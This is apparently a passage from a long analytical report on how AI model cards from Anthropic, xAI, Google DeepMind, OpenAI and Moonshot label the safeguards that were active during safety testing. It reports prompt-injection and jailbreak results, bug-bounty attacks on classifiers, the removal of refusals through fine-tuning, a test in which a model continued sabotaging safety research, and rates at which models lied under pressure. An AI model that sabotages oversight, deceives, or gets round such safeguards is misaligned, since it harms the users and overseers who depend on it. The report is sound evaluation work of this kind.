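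The claude.ai system prompt seems to explain why the rate of harmful answers falls from 3.06% to 1.49%. The rate also falls by about half for Opus 4.8, from 2.54% to 1.21%, without Fable 5's new classifiers. Before the release, Anthropic had rewritten parts of the prompt to address problems its reviewers had found, such as the model suggesting substitutes for self-harm.

A direct check would require testing the bare model with the claude.ai prompt but without the classifiers. Anthropic reports no result for that combination because Mythos models are not available on claude.ai. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is a good substitute. The jump from 58% to 96% on self-harm conversations is far too large to be chance, even with wide margins of error.

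Businesses that build products on the API get Fable 5's classifiers but not the website's system prompt, so the 96% doesn't apply to them unless they write similar instructions. Anthropic recommends that they do.

The low refusal rates don't measure how often the safeguards give users a weaker model. Anthropic counts a refusal when the model declines to engage with a harmless request. If a classifier sends such a request to Opus 4.8 and Opus answers it, presumably no refusal is counted. The launch announcement separately reports that fallback happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to how often a biologist would encounter fallback, since Anthropic designed Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8 for most biology and chemistry requests.

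### When Opus 4.8 earns Fable's score

Fallback can also make the product look less safe than its weights, as it did in tests of prompt injection (hijacking an agent through hidden instructions). The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

In June, Anthropic reported that attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning. In September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a test of the same design on Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. The attacks succeeded in 9.70% of attempts, more than 20 times the rate for Mythos 5.

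The cyber classifier flagged 99% of the requests to Fable 5, and the product passed them to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 had nearly the same result, with 9.26% of attacks succeeding and Opus 4.8 answering 95% of the requests. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. At Opus 4.8's rate of 9.77%, about 36 would have. The unflagged requests may have been easier to handle, but they give no sign that Fable 5.1's weights share Opus 4.8's weakness.

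Anyone who lets Fable 5.1 work on code needs to know about the 9.26%, which a further safeguard against injected instructions reduced to 2.05%. The results for the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself are needed to judge whether Anthropic's training has made the model harder to hijack. Anthropic explains this below the table but labels the row only "Claude Fable 5.1".

Fallback doesn't always have this effect. On another prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the runs in place of Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of those runs and in 0.07% of the runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself. A reader can't tell from the fallback rate alone whether fallback raises or lowers a score, so a complete label would give the rate and a separate score for each model that answered.

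### Why the behavior tests use the bare model

Most of the alignment assessment, which tests for deception, sabotage and similar behavior, covers Mythos 5 alone. Anthropic says it wants to study the model itself rather than the apps or filters around it. It makes the same choice in the chapter on agents, saying that testing Fable 5 "would conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response".

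Testing Mythos 5 is the right choice for most alignment questions. Anthropic's staff and partners use the model without some of the added safeguards, and classifiers built to detect hacking or biology content would not detect a model lying about having finished its work. Researchers testing Fable 5 could also mistake Opus 4.8's good behavior for the new model's.

The main audit doesn't show how the public product behaves. In its risk analysis, Anthropic describes Fable 5's behavior as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. It therefore ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 posed as a user trying to misuse Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and an older model, each behind its usual classifiers. This audit had about 440 investigations per model, compared with about 2,900 in the main audit, and limited the investigator to 50 actions per investigation.

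Requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the conversations. Overall, Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 and the older model.

It is unclear why a mixture of two models would do better than Opus 4.8 alone, since Mythos 5 without safeguards was about as easy to misuse as Opus 4.8 in the main audit. Perhaps the switch itself helps, because Opus 4.8 receives the conversation partway through and can decline to continue. Anthropic reports averages over all the investigations, so readers can't check this by comparing conversations that fell back to Opus 4.8 with those that did not. The audit also covered only misuse, so it doesn't show whether fallback changes what Fable 5 does on its own initiative.

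The UK AI Security Institute also ran alignment tests on a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5. As in its earlier case study, the institute had the model act as a research assistant inside an AI company. Mythos 5 never sabotaged safety research unprompted, and it partly refused to help with such research in 7.2% of cases, less often than the three other Claude models tested.

The institute also gave each model a record in which it seemed to have already begun sabotaging the research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute was unsure what this means for real use, where a model may never encounter such a record. The comparison is also slightly mismatched because the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 but the released versions of the other models. Later training could have changed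 the 14% in either direction.

### Attacks on a stand-in

The classifiers' protection depends on how well they withstand attempts to bypass them. Anthropic and outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards in several ways. The most serious outcome would have been a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
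| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Three security firms | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | From about 20 hours to about ten days | No universal jailbreak; one firm got a working Firefox exploit and completed some simpler tasks |
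| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single requests within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of the tasks |

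Most of the human effort thus went into attacking a different model, Opus 4.8. This was reasonable because a company can let many strangers attack Opus 4.8 without giving them access to a stronger model. Anthropic also chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failed attack was probably due to a block or a refusal rather than the model's lack of skill.

But the stand-in differs from Fable 5 in both its underlying model and its probe. The probe, which is one part of the safeguard, reads the model's internal activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8, using the same data. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are similar but not identical.

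The other difference is refusal training, which an attacker also has to overcome. In a separate test with the added safeguards off, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of malicious coding requests and Mythos 5 refused 90.25%. Opus 4.8 may therefore have been slightly harder to break than Fable 5, and the public competition may make Fable 5 look stronger than it is.

The private competition was too small to show whether Fable 5 is as robust as the stand-in. The public competition produced two successful jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. At that rate, the expected number of successes in 2,000 submissions is 0.04, so finding none in the private competition is almost no evidence either way. Participants in both competitions also lacked API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

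The launch announcement does not mention the stand-in. Under a heading about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says that a bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing". A reader would naturally assume that the testers spent those hours on Fable 5.

The UK institute's result is the most informative because skilled people attacked the final safeguards with their own methods. Comparing it with the unnamed partner's result also shows why a label needs to describe the attack. The partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, with or without a jailbreak, while the institute got answers to such requests within a few hours. Both tested the launch version of the safeguards, but the partner used existing public jailbreaks and the institute developed a new one.

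The institute called its findings interim. It was still testing at the release and was working on changes that might make complete attacks possible. It also warned against using the time it needed to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

In Anthropic's test with an automated attacker, Fable 5 looks much better protected than Opus 4.8, on which the attacker completed 57% of the same tasks. The test measures how well the safeguards keep an attacker from using the stronger model. In an app with fallback, a blocked attacker still gets Opus 4.8 and may have a good chance of completing these fairly simple tasks with it. This is consistent with Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5, because Anthropic claims only that the product adds nothing to what Opus 4.8 already offered.

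### The same names at later dates

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

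Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. This supports its view that the bypass gave no access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

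Fable 5 in July therefore had the same name and weights as the model in the June card, but different safeguards. The June attack results don't cover the new classifier, and a programmer would probably have met more fallbacks in July than the June tests suggest. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5's harmful-request scores were a snapshot from early June. Every score for a safeguarded product needs a date, because a developer can change the safeguards without retraining or renaming the model.

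Anthropic kept the paired names for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September but has not always used them the same way. In the card for the 5.1 models, it repeats the rule that Mythos has no safeguards and Fable has them. In the chapters on harmful requests and agents, however, it says that it ran the tests without the added production safeguards and that the two names are "interchangeable" unless it distinguishes them. Where it does, Mythos 5.1 means the API without a system prompt and Fable 5.1 means claude.ai with one, so the difference is the system prompt rather than the classifiers. Later in the chapter on agents, the prompt injection scores for Fable 5.1 include the classifiers and fallback.

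The main table of harmful-request results lists both the API score (94.67%) and the claude.ai score (99.53%) under the name Fable 5.1. It also lists Fable 5's API score as 96.94%, the same figure as in June, when the classifiers were on. Fable 5.1's API score was measured without classifiers. This difference hardly matters here, because the classifiers had made almost no difference to the June result. Mythos 5's score of 97.09%, in the same table, is a better comparison for the 94.67%, and it also shows that the newer model gave harmful answers somewhat more often.

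## Gemini and Grok model cards: which safeguards were on during testing

xAI's cards for its Grok models are only about eight pages long, so one sentence often has to describe the configuration for a whole group of tests. Google DeepMind writes longer reports on severe risks. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro it usually names the snapshot, but for the weapons and hacking tests it does not say which safeguards were on. With both companies, readers often have to work out for themselves whether refusals or filters could have lowered a score.

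### Harmful requests to Grok

In August 2025, xAI offered Grok 4 through an API for businesses and a web product for consumers. To test refusals, xAI sent thousands of clearly criminal requests in six languages, and another model judged whether Grok refused. xAI then repeated the requests with jailbreaks in the user's message or the system prompt. The public benchmark AgentHarm tests agents on harmful tasks with several steps, and AgentDojo, also public, tests whether prompt injection can hijack them.

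The table also includes results from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Each figure is the share of harmful requests the model complied with or, for AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 web | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Grok 4.20, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
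| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 1% | – | 0% | 0% |
| AgentHarm | 14% | – | 8% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | 2% | – | 0% | 33% |

xAI didn't test system-prompt jailbreaks on the web product because users can't write a system prompt there. It also rounds to the nearest percentage point, so 0% of 3,000 requests could still mean up to 14 harmful answers.

Three safeguards could have produced Grok 4's zeros. xAI trained the model to refuse, put a refusal policy in the system prompt, and added filters that reject some kinds of requests, including ones about biological and chemical weapons. xAI attributes many of the refusals to the policy but doesn't report a rate without it, and it doesn't say whether the filters were on during the test. So the zeros show that some combination of these safeguards stopped nearly all of the requests, but not how much each one contributed.

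### A safeguard written in the system prompt

A refusal policy in the system prompt only helps when the prompt includes it. Someone running stolen weights could leave it out, and API customers may not have it. For example, businesses using Anthropic's API don't receive the claude.ai system prompt.

In the Grok 4 card, xAI states that its filters cover both the API and the web product, but doesn't say whether the refusal policy does too. The low API scores were probably measured with the policy on, since xAI presents them as the effect of its added safeguards. In that case, the scores apply to a business customer only if that customer's requests also include the policy.

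xAI states that it places a fixed safety prompt before every Grok 4 Fast API conversation and adds the customer's system prompt after it. Customers can add restrictions, but xAI trains the model to ignore instructions that conflict with its safety policy.

The same card shows how much a system prompt can change a safety score. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure, Grok 4 Fast lied in 47% of cases with reasoning on and 63% with it off. After xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%, a much larger drop with reasoning on. These figures measure honesty, and the effect on refusals could differ.

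However, xAI contradicts itself about whether Grok 4 Fast's deployed system prompt includes an honesty instruction. When describing the test, it says it has added one to the system prompt, but when reporting the results, it says the deployed prompt has none. The first statement is nearly identical to one in the Grok 4 card, so xAI probably copied it by mistake. If so, the 47% applies to the model as deployed, and the 21% applies only if customers add the instruction themselves.

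The mistake also affects comparisons with Grok 4, which lied in 43% of cases, apparently with an honesty instruction in its prompt. A reader who compares 43% with 47% would conclude that the two models are about equally honest. When both prompts include an honesty instruction, the rates to compare are 43% and 21%, although the instructions may be worded differently.

### What "we remove safeguards" leaves open

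The Grok 4 card has one sentence on the configuration used to test dangerous knowledge and skills: "We remove safeguards when assessing dual-use capabilities." Dual-use capabilities have both harmful and legitimate uses. xAI doesn't say which safeguards it removed.

A developer can easily leave out the system prompt and switch off the filters, but testing without refusal training requires a separate helpful-only model, and xAI mentions none in this card. xAI most likely tested the refusal-trained model without the system prompt or filters, which would correspond to the score of 12, not 60, in the first section's invented example.

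The table shows the results, along with those that xAI published for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026.

| Test | Grok 4 API, 2025 card | Grok 4 web, 2025 card | Grok 4, 2026 card | Grok 4.20, 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 60% | 71% | 55% | 54% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 47% | 44% | – | – |
| Biology questions (WMDP) | 87% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
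| Chemistry questions (WMDP) | 83% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity questions (WMDP) | 79% | – | 79% | 91% |
| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | 43% | – | 43% | 53% |
| Manipulating another model (MakeMeSay) | 12% | – | 13% | 8% |

Oddly, the 2025 card gives separate API and web scores. If both products use the same weights and xAI removed the safeguards from both, something else must explain the 11-point gap in virology. The web version may have had different tools, or the gap may be chance. xAI doesn't give the number of questions, but with 100, 11 points would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

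Grok 4's virology score is 71% in the 2025 card but 55% in the 2026 card, and xAI doesn't explain the difference. In 2025, xAI used only the questions without images. It doesn't mention that limit in 2026, so the later score may include questions with images, which would be harder for a model that reads images poorly. Grok 4.20 scores 54% in the 2026 card, almost the same as Grok 4, but a reader who compared that score with the 71% in the 2025 card would see a large drop in dangerous ability.

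Whether refusal training was still in place probably matters little for the science questions, as for similar ones in the o1 card. Grok 4 scored far above the human experts' 22% in virology. Refusals are more likely to lower scores on hacking and manipulation tests, where the model has to carry out the behavior itself.

### "Pre-mitigation" in the Grok 4.20 card

In April 2026, xAI used a more specific label for its dual-use results, "pre-mitigation performance", which it defines as performance before it implements safeguards. But it also lists refusal training among the safeguards and says that all results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise.

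There are two ways to reconcile these statements. "Pre-mitigation" may be one of the stated exceptions, in which case xAI tested an earlier or separate model without refusal training. Or xAI may have tested the final weights without the input filter but with refusal training still in place. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index credits xAI with reporting helpful-only tests of dual-use abilities, but the wording of the Grok 4.20 card supports that only if the tested model had no refusal training.

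xAI says it ran the harmful-request tests on "the underlying model". This suggests that the input filter was off. If so, the zeros are stronger evidence about the model's own training than Grok 4's zeros are. xAI reports separately that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge", but it gives no exact refusal rate and no result for disguised requests.

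The change in configuration could also explain part of the rise in the agent scores. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, harmful compliance on AgentHarm rose from 14% to 30%, and successful attacks on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 33%. xAI seems to have run the earlier tests with a system prompt that included the refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. If it tested Grok 4.20 without such a prompt, that model may be no easier to misuse than Grok 4 would be without one, but if it kept the prompt, Grok 4.20 is much worse. xAI could have found out how much the prompt mattered by testing both models with and without it.

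The Grok 4.20 card also shows that a system prompt can weaken safeguards. In an automated audit, an AI investigator built scenarios that put pressure on the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of the agent scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged it. For Grok 4, the rate was 16% in both cases. xAI attributes the change to Grok 4.20 being better at following system prompts. Following prompts more closely makes a policy in the prompt more effective, but also makes the model more likely to obey a customer's harmful prompt.

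The 2026 card replaces the separate columns for the API and the web product with a comparison of Grok working alone and Grok working as several cooperating agents, so readers can't check whether business customers and consumers get the same protection.

### Gemini: a named snapshot and unnamed safeguards

In a 2025 survey, FAR.AI criticized Google for reporting only post-mitigation tests of Gemini 1.5. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a different kind of evidence, since it defines critical capability levels as those at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations".

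Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model reached none of these levels. The table shows which version of the model produced the main evidence.

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions | Final | Better than earlier Gemini models on lab skills, with no significant change in virology |
| Open-ended weapons questions and expert red teaming | Similar earlier version | Mostly accurate, but with too little detail or novelty to help much |
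| Hacking challenges | Final | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 simulations of complete attacks |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Similar earlier version | Solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 on situational awareness |

Google DeepMind's disclosure is clearer about model snapshots than OpenAI's original o1 card. The company says the final version showed no "material capability change" from the earlier one. As a precaution, it ran limited extra weapons tests on the final version, but it does not report the scores.

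In the sections on CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, however, Google DeepMind doesn't say how often the model refused, whether filters were on, or whether it used a helpful-only version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company had told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers a version with the filters disabled. It may have done the same here.

As evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind cites preliminary results from a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI models or with internet access alone. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3 Pro. The trial helps in judging whether a model's good answers help people do lab work, but it doesn't measure what the newer model adds.

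The verdicts are also hard to compare over time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, a warning level below the critical one. Gemini 3 Pro didn't, even though it scored higher on some of the biology tests. Google had revised its framework in between to focus on the additional harm expected in the real world instead of mainly on ability. A reader who saw only the two verdicts could wrongly conclude that the newer model was less capable.

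After the revision, it matters more that the results aren't labeled with the safeguards that were on during testing, because expected harm depends on safeguards as well as ability. If Google DeepMind tested a safeguarded model, a finding of little expected harm may hold only while those safeguards work.

Google DeepMind publishes its full results in safety reports and only summarizes them in model cards, so the cards are a poor place to find out which safeguards were on during testing. ConductAtlas reproduces a passage from the February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro card in which Google reports that the model is better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and passes the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google also says it continues to deploy mitigations, but the passage doesn't make clear whether they were on during the tests.

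### What a low score can support

xAI relies on Grok 4's limited hacking ability to justify its safeguards. It argues that the refusal policy is enough for cyber risks because current models are much weaker than human professionals at carrying out complete attacks. Grok 4's 43% on CyBench shows that it can solve at least that share of the challenges. If refusal training lowered the score, the model may be closer to professional level than xAI assumes, and the case for relying on the refusal policy would be weaker. xAI also cites outside testing for this conclusion, but doesn't describe the configuration those testers used.

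Grok 4.20's 8% score on MakeMeSay is even harder to interpret. In this game, the model tries to get another AI to say a codeword without revealing what it is doing. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But xAI penalizes deception in training, and a model that still had this training might score low because it avoids manipulation, even if it is capable of it. OpenAI's post-mitigation o1 refused a persuasion test. The low score is good evidence that Grok 4.20 is weak at manipulation only if xAI tested a version that would attempt it.

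The main doubt about Gemini 3 Pro's biological and chemical results is why its answers lacked detail. Google DeepMind treats this as a sign of limited ability, but a model trained to give safe partial answers, as OpenAI trains its models to do, would leave out the same details even if it could provide them. Expert red teamers can rephrase a question and push for more, which makes this second explanation less likely, but Google DeepMind doesn't say whether they used jailbreaks. The company adds a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests but doesn't say how large it is.

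The hacking result is more convincing because Gemini had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. Even if it refused 90% of the time, it would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of trying at least once in 10 attempts, and would almost certainly try in 200. It also solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so refusals can't have been a general obstacle. It completed none of the 13 simulated attacks, probably because it couldn't with the tools it had. But a filter that blocked every such attack would give the same result, and the report doesn't include the one sentence that could have ruled this out.

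Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts tests of dangerous abilities and tests of safeguards in separate chapters. It has sections on elicitation and, for CBRN weapons, on deliberate underperformance. This layout helps readers avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability, but each capability score still needs a statement of which safeguards were on. This matters for Argon because *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that selected cyber defenders get the model without its guardrails. A low hacking score from a version with guardrails would not show what those defenders, or someone who stole their login details, could do with the unguarded version.

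## gpt-oss: testing an open-weight model after its safeguards are trained away

The public can use the Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the previous sections only through software that a company controls, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, OpenAI trained away the larger model's refusals and then trained it further in biology and hacking to find out how capable a malicious user could make it.

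### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

A downloaded model comes without the outer safeguards of a hosted product, and users can train its refusals away. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can't add safeguards to the copies or revoke access after the release. Anyone who downloads the model is therefore in the same position as the thief in the first section's table of risk questions.

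In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the experiments, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) see a key flaw in how developers assessed earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. Those developers measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would modify that version before using it.

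OpenAI also published refusal results for gpt-oss. On OpenAI's standard test, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in at least 96% of cases in every category, but after the extra training it refused almost no unsafe requests.

### Three versions of one model

The released gpt-oss-120b has two kinds of safeguard in its weights. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

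OpenAI made the helpful-only version by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues report that this can reduce refusals to nearly zero without lowering scores on general science questions.

OpenAI also made domain-trained versions, which it trained first to comply and then in one dangerous field. It trained the biology version on expert questions, finding mistakes in lab protocols and using a web browser. It trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

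A domain-trained model needs its own label because its score estimates what the model could do after someone trains it further, while a helpful-only score estimates what it can already do when it doesn't refuse. A company could also make the model more dangerous unintentionally by training it for ordinary biology research.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. The experiments used a near-final checkpoint, whereas the results in the model card come from the release version, so Wallace and colleagues warn in a footnote that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

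### What each step added in biology

OpenAI presents the biology results as charts. The table gives them in percent, using numbers from an unofficial summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the website Papernotes. The bottom row is OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which it calculated differently from test to test.

| Version | Long answers on biological threats | Tacit lab knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
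|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Helpful-only | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Helpful-only, with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Helpful-only, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Best of three other open-weight models | 76.8 | 74.6 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
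| Human experts | 20 | 80 | 54 | 36 |

The released model scores zero on the questions about biological threats because it refuses to answer them. With the refusals removed, it scores 62.5, and the domain-trained version scores 71.5, so most of the ability to answer these questions was already in the weights that OpenAI was about to publish.

On the other three tests, which look like ordinary lab science, the released model rarely refuses, and the helpful-only version scores about the same. The helpful-only version is four points lower on ProtocolQA, a difference of only about four of the 108 questions. Browsing helps most with tacit knowledge, adding 8.4 points. The biology training adds 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test.

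Domain training doesn't always raise scores, though. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further biology tests with OpenAI. Averaging the figures in the summary gives 45.2% for the helpful-only version, 47.6% with browsing and 46.7% with browsing and biology training. On virology troubleshooting, the score fell from 42.2% for the helpful-only version to 36.4% with browsing and biology training. With 101 questions, a drop of that size could be chance. But a developer that published only the most heavily trained version's score would have understated what the weights can do on this test.

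### Little change in hacking

The released gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on hacking challenges raised its score on the professional-level ones slightly, by less than the margin of error. The trained version scored three points below o3. In five simulated networks, none of the models, including o3, completed an attack without hints, so those results can't show how far each model is from succeeding.

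OpenAI also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four points. Wallace and colleagues think the model's main weaknesses were general, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning good approaches too early. A little more practice at hacking did not fix these weaknesses because gpt-oss already had extensive training as an agent.

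Repeated attempts could help an attacker more. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

### How OpenAI reached its verdict

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach "High" capability in either field. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

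For the biology comparison, OpenAI used a helpful-only o3 with browsing, so refusals didn't lower o3's scores. For hacking, it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

OpenAI's own tests support the claim that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 more strongly than SecureBio's do. According to the summary, the domain-trained gpt-oss scored 53.6% on knowledge of human pathogens, compared with 49.0% for o3, and was slightly ahead in molecular biology. It was well behind only on questions that few experts can answer, with 47.9% to o3's 54.8%. OpenAI says in the model card that SecureBio, which also did manual red teaming, found gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

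OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open-weight models offered. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It used jailbreaks to get those models to answer the questions about biological threats, and disclosed this only in a later version of the card. It did not fine-tune them, and in its own biology tests they had no browser, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them. It therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution for a company deciding whether to release.

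However, OpenAI describes the result in two ways. In the card's introduction, it says that on most tests another open model's default performance came near that of the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss. In the paper, it compares the other model with the *released* gpt-oss, without browsing. The figures support the card's stronger claim for tacit knowledge and the biological threat questions, but on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench the fine-tuned gpt-oss leads the best rival by 4.4 and 7.3 points.

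Comparing each release only with existing models has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A series of open-weight models, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High without any single release looking like a large step.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

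METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. One was to report refusals before and after the fine-tuning, and to say which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. OpenAI's published charts show the helpful-only version separately, so readers can see what each step added.

METR also concentrated on ProtocolQA. The earlier o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a High rating might depend on it. After METR asked for more checks, OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated the scores and reran all the models. It also added training data with faulty protocols to give gpt-oss a better chance of doing well. In response to the reviews, OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench, which uses lab procedures that are not available online.

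OpenAI did not fully meet METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating. It first said the decision was holistic. It later said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders can therefore see how each version scored but not which score would have stopped the release.

METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days.

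### Whether the result is an upper bound

In the model card, OpenAI says it designed the biology testing to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but that the hacking scores are probably "lower bounds" because better tools or elicitation could raise them. The same improvements could also raise the biology scores.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing work among several agents. They also did not resume pretraining, which could have restored knowledge that the data filters removed.

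One experiment suggests that more pretraining might not bring quick gains. OpenAI gave o4-mini, a model trained without the cut in biology text, the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the cut seems to have made little difference. But halving the text on a subject is different from removing the most hazardous documents, and OpenAI did not test what would happen if an attacker added those documents back.

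Attackers can also keep working on the weights long after the release. OpenAI used o3 to create some of the training data, and an attacker today could use a much stronger model.

The estimate was probably too high for most attackers in August 2025, though, because few had OpenAI's training software, expert datasets and budget. It is best read as an estimate of what a skilled, well-funded group could have achieved around that time.

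An unskilled attacker could still benefit from such a group's work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights, which anyone could then download without the start-up's skills or money. OpenAI treated this scenario as outside the scope of the review.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and the model's weights were on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability itself. The news report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to advance the frontier of cyber capability with open weights. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data and practice tasks from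 training but kept general coding skills. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the company's frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but notes that the account appears in a launch post, not a technical report.

If Moonshot's approach succeeded, a helpful-only Kimi would still be weak at hacking, because it would lack the skill rather than refuse to use it. Testers would need a domain-trained version to see how much of the skill an attacker can restore. OpenAI's small gains with gpt-oss are a poor guide to that, since a model whose developer withheld practice in hacking may improve more when given it.

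Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Leaving hacking out of the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned, so the effect depends partly on K3's own training data.

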